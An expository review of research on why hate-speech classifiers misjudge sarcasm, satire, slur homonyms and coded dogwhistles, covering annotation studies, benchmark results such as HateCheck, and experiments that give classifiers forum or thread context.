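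The echo theory explains what a reader has to know to recognise irony. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) imagine that John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament and Mary says, "John was certainly knocked out early." Her remark is ironic if somebody had expected or wanted John to lose. Otherwise the irony fails because there is nothing to echo. Prejudices are easy to echo because everyone knows that some people hold them, but this also means that a stranger can easily believe the professor's post is sincere.

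In *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984), Clark and Gerrig describe the ironist as pretending to be someone with poor judgement speaking to an uninitiated audience. This imagined audience takes the words literally, while the real audience recognises the pretence. A moderator who sees the professor's sentence without her name or the news story is in the position of the imagined audience.

Satirists can also exaggerate. If the professor had written "Women just can't do maths, so I do all the counting in our house, up to nine on a good day", the imaginary man would plainly be a fool. A careful reader wouldn't need to know who wrote the post to recognise the satire, and a classifier that flagged it would make a misreading error. Deadpan satire has few such clues, so mistakes about it are more often missing-context errors.

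Some remarks fall between ironic and sincere. Sperber and Wilson argue that irony comes in degrees, and give the example of Mark Antony's speech in *Julius Caesar*, where he says several times that Brutus is an honourable man, each time more ironically. The sentence, the speaker and the crowd stay the same, but Antony's attitude becomes clearer as the speech goes on.

### What writers meant and what outsiders understood

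Writers tend to overestimate how well their tone comes across. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments in which people believed they could communicate by email more effectively than they could. The paper suggests that writers "hear" their own words in the tone they intend and find it hard to imagine reading them without it. A satirist could therefore leave out a necessary clue without noticing.

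Researchers can measure how often readers misunderstand sarcasm only if they know what the writers meant. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) distinguishes *intended sarcasm*, which the writer meant sarcastically, from *perceived sarcasm*, which a reader interprets as sarcastic. Ordinary annotation records only perceived sarcasm.

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had posted. They also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it without the sarcasm. A linguist read the explanations and rejected unclear ones. After this and other checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. The linguist classed only 82 as satire.

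Three outsiders then judged each tweet in a test set of 459. The researchers chose outsiders of the same gender and from the same country, because earlier studies had found that both affect how people understand sarcasm. The majority verdicts compare with the writers' own labels as follows:

| Writer's label | Outsiders thought it sarcastic | Outsiders thought it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
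| Not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The outsiders missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets (26 of 87), and 45% of the tweets they considered sarcastic were not (50 of 111). Their F1 was 0.62. They also often disagreed with one another, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.39.

The 45% depends on how common sarcasm is. Outsiders mistook 13% of the sincere tweets for sarcasm, and about a fifth of the test set was sarcastic. If only 50 of 1,000 posts on a website were sarcastic, readers would, at the same rates, recognize 35 of them but also mistake about 128 sincere posts for sarcasm. Nearly four out of five posts that looked sarcastic would then be sincere.

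Some of the sarcasm in the dataset is almost impossible to detect without context. A writer had accused one user, in front of a large audience, of lying about having a flight to catch. The user's tweet thanked the writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and added that they would have plenty of time to read on their flight. Without the background, it looks like a fan's message. Another tweet, which is clearly a joke even without context, called staring into the fridge without choosing anything "a cool way to diet". Oprea and Magdy don't report whether the outsiders understood these two tweets. They also didn't repeat the test with the surrounding conversation, so their experiment shows how often outsiders go wrong but not how many of those mistakes context would have prevented.

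Oprea and Magdy also re-examined an older dataset in which some tweets had carried a hashtag such as #sarcasm, which the dataset's makers removed before showing the tweets to annotators. Of the 831 tagged tweets that were still online, the annotators had recognised only 345, or 42%, as sarcastic. This figure probably understates how well readers recognise sarcasm. A tag may only name a topic, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and people may add one when they think their sarcasm would otherwise be unclear. The tag is also part of the text, so a content-only classifier could normally use it.

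Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, recorded when three students asked for context while labelling 3,020 Reddit comments from six forums about politics, religion and technology. The students could ask to see the discussion thread and the web page it was about, and also consult the commenter's earlier posts. On average they asked for context on 30% of the comments, though one student asked for 12% and another for 56%. The odds that at least one student asked were about 4.5 times as high for comments that any of them finally labelled ironic as for comments that none of them did.

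One comment on the forum for conservatives began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz", referring to the Republican senator Ted Cruz. All three students asked for context. The forum's name suggested that the praise was sincere, but the commenter had repeatedly criticized Cruz elsewhere, and the students decided that the praise was ironic. A program given only the forum's name as context might have become more confident in the wrong answer.

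Students who asked for context first had to guess without it. The three of them did this 1,948 times in total and changed their minds in 489 cases, or 25%:

| First guess | Cases | Changed after seeing context |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic | 775 | 383 (49%) |
| Sincere | 1,173 | 106 (9%) |

After seeing the context, the students therefore changed their judgement from joking to sincere much more often than from sincere to joking. They already felt unsure about these comments, so the table leaves out any that they misread with confidence. Nobody asked the commenters what they had meant, and some students might have changed their answers on a second reading anyway. Even though the students could request context, their average kappa was only 0.34.

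The researchers also trained a simple classifier on only the text of the comments. Its strongest signs of irony included exclamation marks and the word "yeah", and its F1 was 0.38. The classifier's odds of making a mistake were about 2.6 times as high for comments on which a student had asked for context. Wallace and colleagues take this as evidence that programs need context too. The result is suggestive, but comments can be difficult for both people and programs for other reasons, such as unusual wording. The students' labels for these comments may also be less reliable, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may have been correct.

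### Viewers who had plenty of context

Two studies of American television found that people disagreed about what a satirist meant even when they had seen the satirist perform on a familiar comedy show, so missing context is not the only problem.

In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) studied *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert parodied conservative commentators and rarely broke character. They showed 332 students a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host. He introduced her as a "super liberal lefty" and claimed that conservatives were right and liberals wrong. The students then rated statements, including one that Colbert pretended to be joking but meant what he said.

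Conservative and liberal students found Colbert equally funny, but the more conservative students were more likely to think that he meant what he said. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*, LaMarre explained that these students knew Colbert was satirically playing a conservative, but believed his real targets were liberals. LaMarre was correcting widespread press reports that conservatives didn't get the joke. A reader or a program can therefore recognise satire and still misidentify its target.

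Political views had a modest effect, explaining about 6% of the variation in the students' answers after the researchers controlled for factors such as sex, income and party. Women were more likely than men to think that Colbert meant what he said, a difference as large as that between students four steps apart on the seven-step political scale. Students who watched the show more often were less likely to think he meant it, perhaps because familiarity helped them understand him, or because people who understood him watched more. The students also lacked an important piece of context, which was what Colbert said out of character.

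The older study concerns *All in the Family*, a comedy series that began in 1971. Its main character, Archie Bunker, is a bigot who uses ethnic slurs and argues with his liberal son-in-law, Mike. The producers said they wanted to make prejudice look absurd. Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach published a survey of viewers in 1974, and *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976) describes it in detail.

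Vidmar and Rokeach questioned 237 white high school students in a small Midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults about the sitcom *All in the Family*. They used six questions about ethnic groups to divide each sample into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half. Both halves enjoyed the show about equally, but in both countries the more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end.

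Viewers could admire Archie and still realize that the show was making fun of him, so admiring him isn't quite the same as missing the satire. The most direct question was whom the show was making fun of. Johnson reports a significant difference in the answers only among the Canadians, where the less prejudiced half named Archie more often. Most viewers in every group thought that Mike made more sense. Longreads' summary that most bigoted viewers didn't see the show as satire goes beyond these results.

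Johnson then surveyed Jewish and other high school students, expecting the more open-minded Jewish students to be more likely to recognize Archie as the butt of the joke, but the results didn't support this. The evidence that prejudice stops people from recognizing satire is therefore mixed, but both television studies show that people can watch the same performance and disagree about which side it supports. Giving a classifier or a moderator the thread wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement.

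### Programs trained on sarcasm

The best program that Oprea and Magdy tested had an F1 of 0.36 on the writers' own labels, compared with 0.62 for the outsiders. The same program scored 0.87 on an older dataset that used hashtags as labels, apparently because it had learned to find the kind of sarcasm that people tag. Those programs are now obsolete, but the gap between the two scores is still a reason to be cautious about a high score on any test whose labels don't come from the writers.

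In *Transfer Learning via Lexical Relatedness*, Cabrera, Lei and Ortega (2025) tested whether training a classifier on sarcasm helps it detect hate speech. They trained a BERT-based classifier on sarcastic Reddit comments, shown with their parent comments, and then on hate speech. On 998 online comments, the sarcasm training raised the share of hateful comments that the classifier found by 9.7%. On hateful posts that avoid open insults, the classifier's flags became more accurate, but it missed more of the hate.

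The experiment supplied context for sarcasm, but the paper describes none for the hate speech. The experiment also didn't test whether the classifier could tell hate speech from satire of it. One of the paper's examples of sarcasm mocks people who defend segregation, and a classifier that learns to associate sarcasm with hidden hatred could flag comments like it.

Cabrera and colleagues also discuss earlier work in which GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, sorted posts into normal speech, open hate and implicit hate. It had trouble telling sarcasm from opinion. Judged against human labels, only 33% of its positive answers were correct, and it found 46% of the positive cases. These figures don't describe the much more capable models that moderators now have. A better model should recognise more of the clues in a text, such as the absurdity of dieting by staring into a fridge. But the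 thank-you message to the writer in Edinburgh contains hardly any clues, and a model given only the message would have to guess.

A fair test of a current model would use posts whose writers had explained what they meant. The model would classify each post twice, once alone and once with its thread and the writer's earlier posts. The difference in errors would show how much the missing context matters, and any errors that remained with context would be posts the model still misreads.

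### Abuse presented as a joke

If a website allows satire, people can post abuse and say that they were joking, so trying to protect satirists may also protect some bigots. Cabrera and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often use sarcasm to mask abuse.

Suppose 100 posts repeat a bigoted claim, 80 sincerely and 20 as satire. A website that removes them all makes 20 mistakes. If it exempts posts that look like satire, and its moderators are as accurate as the outsiders who judged the tweets, it will make about 17 mistakes, removing 6 satirical posts and leaving up about 11 sincere ones. But bigots can learn to sound satirical, and if 30% of their posts pass as satire, 24 sincere posts will stay up and the total will rise to 30 mistakes, compared with 20 under no exemption.

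Satire can also do harm when the satirist means well. When *All in the Family* began, critics including the psychiatrist Alvin Poussaint feared that it would make bigotry seem justified. Its defenders expected viewers to laugh at their own prejudices and give them up. Vidmar and Rokeach couldn't settle this with their survey, because they questioned people only once and so couldn't tell whether the series had changed anybody's mind.

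Some evidence suggests that disparaging comedy reinforces prejudice. *Black Ish*, a paper on racial comedy, describes a 2004 study by Mastro and Tropp in which participants rated the Black characters in a sitcom clip less positively after seeing negative stereotypes. Those who were already highly prejudiced felt the stereotypes confirmed their views. This is only indirect evidence about satire. A sitcom that uses a stereotype for laughs isn't necessarily mocking the people who believe it, and participants' opinions of fictional characters may differ from their opinions of real people.

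The Colbert experiment gives a weaker hint that satire persuades. Students who thought Colbert approved of journalists travelling with American troops in Iraq were more likely to approve of it themselves. LaMarre and colleagues suggest that what people believe about a comedian's opinions may influence their own. The students' views could also have shaped what they thought Colbert believed, since the researchers theorise that people see their existing views in ambiguous satire.

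It is also unclear whether *All in the Family* offended viewers. Soon after the show began, its network, CBS, paid for a telephone poll in which most viewers, including those from ethnic minorities, said it didn't offend them. But in a 1972 survey, it was the second most popular programme among white men and only the twenty-ninth among other men. People can dislike a comedy for many reasons, so the lower ranking doesn't show that it offended them.

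If satire harms people regardless of its purpose, a website may decide to ban it, as it might ban a slur in every context. A website that wants to allow satire but remove abuse still has to tell them apart.

Critics of content-only classifiers can reply that context exposes false claims to be joking as well as protecting real jokes. The Reddit experiment supports them, since the students withdrew about half of their "ironic" guesses once they saw more context. If someone says a racist post was a joke but has seriously expressed the same view in a dozen other threads, that history is good evidence against them, and a content-only classifier doesn't receive it.

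Context is less useful when people plan ahead to hide what they mean. The Twitter users who explained their tweets to Oprea and Magdy had little reason to lie, but someone facing a ban has one. If a person always posts in the same mocking tone, readers have no sincere posts to compare with the rest. Colbert's viewers had a similar problem because he seldom broke character on the show.

A website could instead ask satirists to mark their posts as satire, which would put the missing information into the text. Few people seem to do this unprompted. None of the 777 sarcastic tweets in Oprea and Magdy's dataset had any of the usual sarcasm hashtags. Bigots could also label their own posts as satire, and much deadpan satire would stop being funny if labelled.

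## Test sets for words with an innocent and an abusive meaning

The Reddit slur corpus contains little evidence about homonyms, but other researchers have built tests around words with an innocent and an abusive meaning. People often call all such words homonyms, but there are three kinds, and neighbouring words are a much better guide to the meaning of some than of others.

### Three kinds of double meaning

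True homonyms have unrelated meanings. The t-slur is also short for a car's transmission, and a slur for lesbians is also a word for a sea wall. Unrelated meanings usually appear near different words, so a reader who sees "rebuilt" and "fluid" next to the t-slur can tell that it means a transmission without knowing who wrote the sentence.

Many other words have related senses. "Queer" meant "strange" long before it meant "gay", and "black" and "white" can describe colours, people or the two sides in a chess game. Related senses are harder to separate because they share more of their neighbouring words. For example, "attack", "threaten" and "lose" can appear near "black" and "white" whether the text is about people or chess.

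A code is an ordinary word that a group adopts as a covert name for something else. In 2016, white supremacists on the forum 4chan began replacing slurs with the names of technology companies and products, such as "skypes" for Jews. People who use a code want outsiders to take the word in its ordinary meaning, so a coded message may make perfect sense when read that way.

A single sentence is nearly always enough to identify the sense of an ordinary word. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose the right dictionary sense for 4,861 words in context. Always picking the most common sense gives 61.6% accuracy. GPT-5.5 reached 94.2% with a short prompt containing a single sentence, and 95.2% with a fuller prompt that included the surrounding sentences. When the researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time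 for two smaller models, adding the surrounding sentences raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Many of the hardest cases involve closely related senses, such as whether "say" means speaking aloud or stating an opinion. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 difficult items and all chose the same sense for only 35.5% of them. When the researchers merged similar senses, agreement rose to 63.1%. The meanings "gearbox" and "trans woman" are much further apart than the two senses of "say", so true homonyms should be among the easier cases.

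### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote the short sentences in *HateCheck* (2020) to find out what hate speech classifiers get wrong. They chose 29 types of sentence after reviewing earlier research and interviewing staff at 16 organizations, most of which monitor online hate. Eleven of the types are harmless sentences that resemble hate. One of these types has 30 sentences with harmless "homonyms" of slurs. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) quotes one about building a new sea wall near the beach. Another, "I had this queer feeling we were being watched", uses a sense related to the slur rather than a true homonym.

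Five trained annotators checked each sentence in HateCheck. HateCheck excludes any sentence that fewer than four of them labelled as intended, along with the others from the same template. It also excludes sentences whose meaning depends on the conversation or community they appear in. It can therefore reveal only where a classifier misreads sentences that people understood without context.

The original study tested two BERT classifiers, Perspective, and SiftNinja, another commercial moderation tool. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, later gave the sentences to three small language models. A good classifier would flag all the hateful sentences with slurs and none of the homonyms:

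| Classifier | Hateful slurs flagged | Harmless homonyms flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiftNinja | 50% | 67% | −17 |
| BERT, second training set | 41% | 30% | 11 |
| BERT, first training set | 60% | 33% | 27 |
| Perspective | 66% | 37% | 29 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 82% | 37% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 4% | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 26% | 69 |

SiftNinja flagged the harmless homonyms more often than the hateful slurs. Mistral made the fewest mistakes on homonyms, but partly because it flagged less readily, and it also missed 39% of the hateful slurs. The difference between the two columns is a fairer measure, and all three language models did better on it than all four older classifiers.

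With only 30 homonym sentences, an error rate of one third is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. The comparison between the studies is also approximate, because Melis and colleagues used all the sentences, including those the original team had dropped. The sentences had been public for years, and Flan-T5 was the only model for which Melis and colleagues could rule out exposure to them in training. These models are small, and more capable ones should do better.

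Llama had more trouble with reclaimed slurs and quoted hate than with homonyms. It wrongly flagged 71% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs and 94% of those that quoted hate to condemn it. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also had particular trouble with people who quote or refer to hate speech while opposing it.

These results apply to English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but has no homonym test, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples.

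### Black and white in chess

In June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, citing "harmful and dangerous" content. It restored the channel within 24 hours and never gave a more specific reason. Radić suspected that talk of "black against white" had caused the block.

Nobody outside YouTube knows whether Radić was right, but the incident prompted *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2020), which tested two hate speech classifiers on 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels. One classifier was trained on tweets and the other, a BERT model, on posts from a white supremacist forum. The researchers then read 1,000 of the flagged comments and judged 82.4% harmless, 11.9% hateful and the rest unclear.

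They also checked 100 flagged comments from each classifier separately, which allows a rough estimate of the totals:

| Trained on | Comments flagged | Hateful, in sample of 100 | Harmless, in sample of 100 | Estimated harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1.25% (about 8,500) | 5 | 87 | 7,400 |
| White supremacist forum | 0.43% (about 2,900) | 15 | 82 | 2,400 |

More than four in five flags were wrong, yet the classifiers wrongly flagged only about 1.1% and 0.4% of all comments. Hate is so rare in chess discussions that even a low false positive rate produces mostly false alarms. The samples suggest that each classifier found a little over 400 hateful comments, so the one trained on tweets raised about three times as many false alarms to find about the same amount of hate. Nobody checked the comments that neither classifier flagged, so the study doesn't show how much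 hate they missed.

The published examples are misreading errors. One comment says that "White's attack on Black is brutal" and mentions the black king. Another discusses the move Kg4. Any reader who knows chess would understand these comments without seeing the video. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suspect that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" caused the classifiers to flag the comments, but they didn't test this by removing the words.

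Shorter comments could be ambiguous without context. "Black deserved to lose" is an ordinary comment below a video of a chess game, but could be racist below a video of a boxing match. The channel's name would usually be enough to tell which meaning is intended.

### Words in dictionary sentences

HateCheck covers a few well-known slurs. *Hateful Word in Context Classification* (Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam, 2024) covers 826 terms that have at least one offensive or derogatory sense in Wiktionary, an online dictionary that anyone can edit. Its dataset, HateWiC, contains 4,029 of Wiktionary's example sentences. Annotators saw a sentence, the term and its definition, and rated how hateful the term's meaning was in that sentence. Each sentence received three ratings.

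Annotators often disagreed, even with the definition in front of them. When the researchers reduced the ratings to hateful or not hateful, all three annotators agreed on 60% of the sentences, and alpha was 0.45.

The researchers also found 319 senses that most annotators labelled hateful in one sentence and harmless in another. "Carrot cruncher" means someone from a rural background. All three annotators considered it harmless when a writer joked about having "turned into a carrot cruncher", and strongly hateful when somebody swore at another person and called them one. Choosing the right dictionary sense therefore doesn't settle whether a word is abusive, although the rest of the sentence does in this example.

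Some of the 319 senses may be on the list by chance, because the dataset has only about two sentences per sense and two groups of three annotators often reach different verdicts on borderline cases.

A version of BERT with extra training on hateful text, given both the sentence and the definition, classified 80% of the sentences correctly. Its accuracy was 91% for senses with consistent labels but 49% for the 319 senses with mixed labels, no better than tossing a coin. Sentences that use the same sense have the same definition, so the definition can't help a program tell them apart, and without it accuracy on the mixed senses rose slightly, to 55%. But no program can predict labels that differ by chance, so the low score is weak evidence either that the classifier misread the sentences or that the sentences lacked context.

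In a follow-up, *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) tested which features of the annotators and the sentences predicted whether an annotator would disagree with the majority. They measured the strength of each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. The value was 0.14 for the annotator's identity, 0.07 for the aspect of a person that the word refers to (such as ethnicity, appearance or profession), and 0.06 for sentence length. The combination of annotator and aspect had a value of 0.29, and the researchers conclude that disagreement depends on who is interpreting what.

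That last figure exaggerates the effect, because V tends to rise as researchers divide the same data into more groups. V is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of labels, and by chance chi-squared would be about as large as the number of groups. Combining 48 annotators with about ten aspects gives about 480 groups, so with about 12,000 labels, chance would produce a V of about √(480/12,000) = 0.2. Readers do differ, but the evidence that they differ in distinctive ways about particular kinds of word is weaker than it looks.

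In one disagreement, an annotator called the word "napoleon" hateful in a sentence where a woman "attacked her napoleon". The researchers suggest that the sentence was too short to make clear whether "napoleon" was a food or a person. But the annotator had also seen a definition saying that it was a pastry, so carelessness is at least as likely.

### Codes and dogwhistles

A *dogwhistle* is an expression that means one thing to a broad audience and something else, often hateful, to a smaller group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) presents a glossary of 340 dogwhistles. One is "cosmopolitan", which the American senator Josh Hawley used in 2019 when he called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". Many listeners would take the word to mean "worldly", but others heard an attack on Jews. The rest of the speech fits both readings, which makes the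 second easy to deny.

Benign-looking text can therefore be abusive, and classifiers do miss it. Perspective gave hateful sentences much lower toxicity scores when they contained a dogwhistle instead of a slur or a group's usual name.

Flagging every post that contains a word from the glossary would be a poor solution. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the innocent meanings may be more common than the coded ones, as with "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve". If 2% of the posts that mention bankers use the word as a code for Jews, and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, a program that flags all the posts will be wrong 49 times for every time it is right. A program that flags none of them would make the fewest errors, but it would miss every coded use.

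To understand a code, a reader has to know that it exists and then decide whether this writer is using it. A language model can learn from its training data that a code exists. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 what the dogwhistles in their glossary meant, without showing it any sentences. It gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers to a plain question, and in 54% when the prompt defined dogwhistles and hinted at a secret meaning. Its answers were correct 56% of the time for established political terms and 29% of the time for online slang.

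In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested people and models on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dogwhistle. Paid online workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained one 66.8% of the time. All four models did better, and the best reached 86.7%. When the task also included explaining the dogwhistle's meaning, the workers were right 47% of the time and the best model 73.5%. Better knowledge of the codes evidently helps. But the test was easier than real moderation, since a quarter of the sentences contained no word from the glossary in any sense. The researchers also kept only sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled the same way, which excluded the most ambiguous cases.

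Examples from outside the message help a great deal with codes that a model doesn't know. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) examines the vocabulary of two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront. When Llama 3.3 paraphrased one Incels post about a film, it turned the forum's expressions for suicide and mass murder into romance and emotional distress. Experts judged 44.7% of the model's definitions of Incels words correct when it was given no context, and 90.3% when it was given ten posts that used the word. Some of the improvement may have come from the rest of the longer prompt, which also named the forum and its ideology.

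The ten posts provided context about how a community uses a word, but not about what one writer meant by it. A website could collect such examples once and give them to a classifier with every message that contains the word. This takes less work than supplying each message's thread, but it is possible only after someone has noticed the coded meaning. Noticing a new meaning is harder than choosing from a list of known ones. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) concerns this harder task, in which a program must discover a word's senses by itself.

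*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested recent models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, where the phrase in the title is a disguised complaint about food. No model led on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the best F1. The reviews weren't abusive, so the scores may not carry over to hate speech.

### Errors that a better model would still make

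When true homonyms appear in full sentences, classifiers fail mostly by misreading the text. HateCheck is designed so that every homonym error is a misreading, and the language models separated homonyms from hateful slurs better than the older classifiers did. Even a text-only BERT made few such mistakes on the Reddit slur corpus. The 94% accuracy on general vocabulary suggests that current models should make even fewer.

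Short messages can be too ambiguous for even a more capable model to classify reliably from the text alone. "My [t-slur] is finally home" could be about a car back from the garage or a demeaning remark about a partner. Nobody has measured how common such messages are, and existing tests mostly leave them out. The Reddit corpus lacks the shortest comments, and HateCheck excludes anything ambiguous.

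As classifiers improve, they make fewer errors, but missing context, which the critics blame, accounts for a larger share of them. In a made-up example, 950 of 1,000 posts containing a homonym of a slur are clear from the text, and 50 are too short to settle. Ten of those 50 are abusive. The best rule for the unclear posts is to allow them all, which misses the 10 abusive ones. An older classifier that also misreads 10% of the clear posts makes 95 more errors, so missing context accounts for about a tenth of its 105 errors. A newer one that misreads 1% of the clear posts makes about 10 more, so missing context accounts for about half of its roughly 20 errors.

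New codes don't follow this pattern. A model that has never seen a code can sometimes infer it from an odd sentence, such as a complaint that uses a software company's name for the people "moving into the neighbourhood". But if the innocent reading makes sense, nothing in the message will reveal the code, and a better model will only be more confident that the message is harmless.

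## Classifiers that are given context

Researchers have tried to reduce classifiers' mistakes by giving them context, such as the name of the forum, the earlier messages in the thread, the pattern of replies around a message and facts about the writer. Average scores have usually risen only a little, and some have fallen.

### The name of the forum

After criticizing content-only classifiers in 2022, Kurrek and colleagues ran an experiment on their own corpus of Reddit slurs. They first represented Reddit's forums by the people who use them. From all public comments posted before September 2019, they kept 10,400 active forums and the 12.2 million people who had commented at least ten times in one of them. For each pair of forums, they counted the people active in both. They then used GloVe, an algorithm that usually represents words by the words they appear with, to turn these counts into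 a vector of 150 numbers for each forum. Forums that share many users tend to get similar vectors.

The similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*)/(|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To check the vectors, the researchers added the vector for a city's forum to the vector for a sport's forum and looked for the local team's forum near the result. For example, Toronto plus baseball gives the Toronto Blue Jays. The right team was among the five nearest forums in 81% of these tests. The vectors also reflected attitudes. The nearest neighbours of a supportive forum for trans people were other supportive forums, and those of GenderCritical were other forums hostile to trans people.

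These vectors played only a small part in detecting abuse, because the only context the most accurate classifier received was the forum's name. BERT can read two pieces of text separated by a marker, so the researchers gave it the comment followed by the name. In another version, they also added the names of the five most similar forums, which they found using the vectors.

| BERT's input | Accuracy | Derogatory flagged | Non-derogatory flagged | Reclaimed flagged | Homonyms flagged |
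|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 88.6% | 88.1% | 10.3% | 47.2% | 6.3% |
| Comment and forum name | 89.3% | 88.1% | 9.0% | 39.6% | 5.1% |
| Comment, forum name and five similar forums | 89.2% | 87.8% | 8.8% | 39.8% | 4.8% |

Giving the classifier the forum's name corrected 1,364 of its 39,811 labels but made 1,067 correct ones wrong. Almost all of the net gain came from fewer false positives. With the name, the classifier avoided 765 false positives and made 480 new ones. It also caught 599 derogatory comments that the text-only version had missed, but missed 587 that the text-only version had caught.

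Going by the percentages, the classifier wrongly flagged about 219 fewer comments that quote, discuss or object to slurs, 42 fewer reclaimed uses and 24 fewer homonyms. Accuracy improved most on reclaimed uses, by 7.6 percentage points. These make up only 1.4% of the corpus, so this large improvement for a small group of writers added 0.1 points to overall accuracy. With the name, the classifier still flagged two in five reclaimed uses.

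The text-only classifier already handled most homonyms, so adding the name could correct few errors. This counts against the critics, who had chosen homonyms as an example of where such classifiers fail.

Training BERT involves random choices, so retraining the text-only version would also have changed some labels, and the researchers don't report how many. But chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a split this uneven would almost never happen if each of the 2,431 changes were equally likely to help or hurt.

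Kurrek and colleagues also added the forum's name to a logistic regression, but its accuracy stayed at 80.0%. A logistic regression gives the name a single weight, which adds the same amount to the score of every comment from that forum. Suppose the words in a comment add up to a score of zero, which means a probability of 50%. If the name of a hostile forum adds 1.5, the probability rises to 82%, and if the name of a supportive forum subtracts 1.5, it falls to 18%. But the name can't change how the program treats particular words, for example by making the t-slur count for less on a car forum. With the name, the program wrongly flagged about 356 fewer harmless comments but missed about 359 more derogatory ones. BERT can combine the name with the words around a slur, which may be why the name helped it more.

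The published examples suggest that adding the name often corrected errors the classifier had made by misreading the text. One corrected comment complained that Atlanta was full of Black and Hispanic people and used a slur for each group, so it was abusive. Another praised a woman who had nearly hit a man because he had called her security guard the n-slur. A careful reader would have judged both correctly from the text alone. Nobody has sorted the 1,364 corrected errors into those caused by misreading and those caused by missing context.

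The experiment could also overstate or understate how much the forum's name helps. The researchers spread each forum's comments across the training and test data, so the classifier had usually been trained on other comments from the same forum, which would not be the case for a new forum. But when the researchers checked the corpus's parody forum with the threads in view, they changed 44 of 100 derogatory labels. If a classifier used the forum's name to recognize such parodies, the test would count its correct answers as mistakes.

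### The earlier messages in the thread

The experiments with parent comments seem to support the critics less. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers on Wikipedia comments, with and without the parent, and tested them on comments that annotators had judged with the parent visible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% by chance.

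| Classifier | AUC without parent | AUC with parent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labels made without context | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| BERT, trained on labels made with context | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| BERT, trained on 100,000 news comments | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| Perspective | 79.3% | 81.9% |

None of the classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount, and the researchers concluded that they had found no evidence that context helps. This doesn't show that context is unhelpful, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic. Each training set had about 90 toxic comments, which is very few for learning how a reply's meaning depends on the comment it answers. Each test had about 30, which is too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

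The two classifiers that seemed to improve had not been trained to use a parent comment. The researchers joined its text to the reply during the test. Since toxic comments tend to attract toxic replies, an insult in the parent can raise the scores of replies that are in fact toxic, even if the classifier does not use the relationship between the two comments.

Xenos and colleagues tried the same method with Perspective on their 10,000 news comments. Adding the parent did not visibly change the size of Perspective's errors over all the comments, but it clearly reduced them for comments on which the two groups of annotators differed by at least 20 percentage points. The critics would predict this, since context should help where it changes the meaning. But most of those comments looked milder in context, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would have reduced the errors. Joining a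 harmless parent to an offensive-looking reply might lower the score just by diluting the offensive words.

Menini and colleagues' results seem to show that classifiers perform worse with context. Their BERT classifier had an F1 of 0.893 when it read and was scored on isolated tweets, 0.766 when it also received the previous tweet, and 0.756 when it received the whole thread. (Each figure is the average of the F1 for abusive tweets and the F1 for harmless tweets.) A similar gap remained when they repeated the comparison with equal numbers of abusive tweets in both datasets.

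However, the two scores come from tests with different correct answers. The annotators who saw only the tweets had followed the swear words closely, which is an easy rule for a program to learn. Annotators who saw the threads had often decided that the swearing was friendly. The experiment therefore changed both the classifier's input and the labels:

| Input | F1 on labels made without context | F1 on labels made with context |
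|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.893 | Not tested |
| Tweet and earlier tweets | Not tested | 0.756 to 0.766 |

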